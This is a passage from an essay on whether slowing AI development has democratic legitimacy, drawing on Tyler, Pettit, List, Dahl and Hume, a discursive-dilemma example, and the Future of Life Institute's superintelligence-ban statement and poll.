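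The psychologist Tom Tyler's work suggests that distrust need not be permanent. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), his study of Chicago residents' experiences with the police and courts, found that acceptance of legal authorities depended more on whether people thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got the outcome they wanted. People cared about having a chance to state their case and about officials being neutral and respectful. An AI authority that held open hearings and applied its rules consistently might therefore win over some people who disliked its decisions. Surveys that name only "the government" or "companies" would not capture this effect, because they specify who decides but not how.

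Tyler's finding may not transfer well to AI. Many of the people in the study had dealt with a police officer or a judge in person, while most citizens would know an AI agency only from the news. Their opinion of it might depend mainly on which party held the White House. And Tyler studied perceived legitimacy, which an authority could gain by staging hearings it intended to ignore. Such hearings would fail Pettit's standard, which requires that a challenge be able to change the decision.

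Lundgren and Tallberg cite Tyler's book and five other works for the claim that people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences, but they did not test this themselves. Tyler's main result is somewhat different, since people in Chicago often accepted fair decisions that went against them. A slowdown would also depend mostly on companies complying, and their managers might resist a policy that 80% of the public supported.

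### When majorities contradict themselves

Suppose a country has three groups of equal size and everyone votes on three claims. Everyone agrees that a central authority over AI should exist only if the first two claims are both true.

| | AI should slow down | Slowing AI needs a central authority | A central authority should exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group two | Yes | No | No |
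| Group three | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, by two to one | Yes, by two to one | No, by two to one |

Each group's views are consistent, even though majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. People in group two might agree with David Sacks that the leading companies can slow down by themselves. People in group three might like fast progress and see the need for a powerful enforcer as one more reason not to slow down.

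Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that no method of combining people's views on connected claims can handle every consistent set of individual opinions, treat all people and all claims alike, and still always give a complete and consistent result.

The country could vote on the first two claims and accept the third because it follows from them, but it would then get an authority that two-thirds of its people oppose. Or it could vote only on the authority and reject it, even though most people want AI to slow down and most think only an authority could slow it. The outcome therefore depends on who chooses the questions, and Dahl warned about this power over the agenda.

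Evidence could partly resolve this problem, because the second claim is about facts. If evidence showed that companies could slow down voluntarily, group one would no longer have a reason to want an authority, and groups one and two could have their slowdown without it. If evidence showed that companies couldn't, people in group two would have to choose between accepting an authority and giving up the slowdown. Their choice would decide the result, and the original vote does not show what it would be.

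Pollsters have measured whether people want to slow AGI, but apparently not whether they believe that slowing it requires a central authority. Since 83% of Fathom's respondents wanted to slow AGI, a majority would be certain to hold both views only if more than 67% believed that a central authority was required. Even then, some of the people who held both views might reject the authority without contradicting themselves, because they could want AI to slow down but think that a central authority would be worse than not slowing it.

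Theorists disagree about how much such contradictions matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates Kenneth May with the view that a fair method of counting votes is enough to make the result legitimate. Kenneth Arrow's work suggests that the results must also be rational. Legislatures usually avoid the problem by voting on a single bill covering both the slowdown and its enforcer, which forces people like those in group two to decide.

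### Has anyone agreed to the present pace?

So far the burden of proof has been on those who want to slow AI, but the people speeding it up don't have a public mandate either. The Future of Life Institute made this point in a statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, October 22, 2025).

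The statement requires strong public support for lifting the ban but does not mention it as a condition for imposing one. It also doesn't define "strong", which could mean 51% or 80%, or specify whether the public is that of the United States or the whole world, and whether a poll would be enough or people would have to vote. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the AI researcher Stuart Russell describes the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That fits the condition that scientists agree superintelligence is safe, but not the condition of public support, which would keep it illegal even after scientists had agreed, if the public still didn't want it.

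The institute published a poll alongside the statement, and its leaders overstated the results. Only 5% of Americans supported the present unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but some of them may have been unsure or may have wanted a regulated race. The majority who wanted superhuman AI to wait for proof of safety, or never to be built, are better evidence of opposition to a race. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable and that the institute had, but the institute had polled only 2,000 Americans.

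Aguirre's underlying argument, which does not depend on the poll, is that AI companies expose everyone to serious risks, and that doing so normally requires consent or some other good justification. The companies never obtained consent, so they can't treat the present pace as a neutral default and expect only their opponents to justify themselves. Dahl's club is also relevant because, if companies decide which systems exist before the public can discuss them, voters can choose only among the consequences.

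Canceling a chatbot subscription makes a person no safer from a dangerous model, which weakens the reply that people consent by using AI. David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

A better reply is that inventors don't usually need permission. Nobody held a referendum on the printing press, and a company that builds a product does not claim the right to rule anyone, so theories of legitimate government may not apply to it directly. John Stuart Mill argued that a state may restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others, which protects companies whose models are harmless but permits restrictions on models that endanger other people. Pettit's idea of domination applies to private power too, so a company that could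 transform everyone's life at will would be a problem even if it never gave an order.

Delay also affects people who never agreed to it. A two-year pause could delay a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and a woman with the disease may die before it arrives. If everyone affected had to consent, she could veto the pause and a neighbour who fears AI could veto continued development, so no pace would be permissible. The lack of consent therefore counts against the present pace, but it does not show that a slower one would be legitimate.

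AI companies' strongest defence is that elected governments could have restricted them and mostly chose not to. This gives the present pace of development some democratic backing, although a gridlocked legislature may fail to act even when most of its members want to. If companies rely on this defence, they cannot object that a law to slow them down lacks a democratic mandate, provided that the law respects basic rights and gives them a fair way to challenge decisions.
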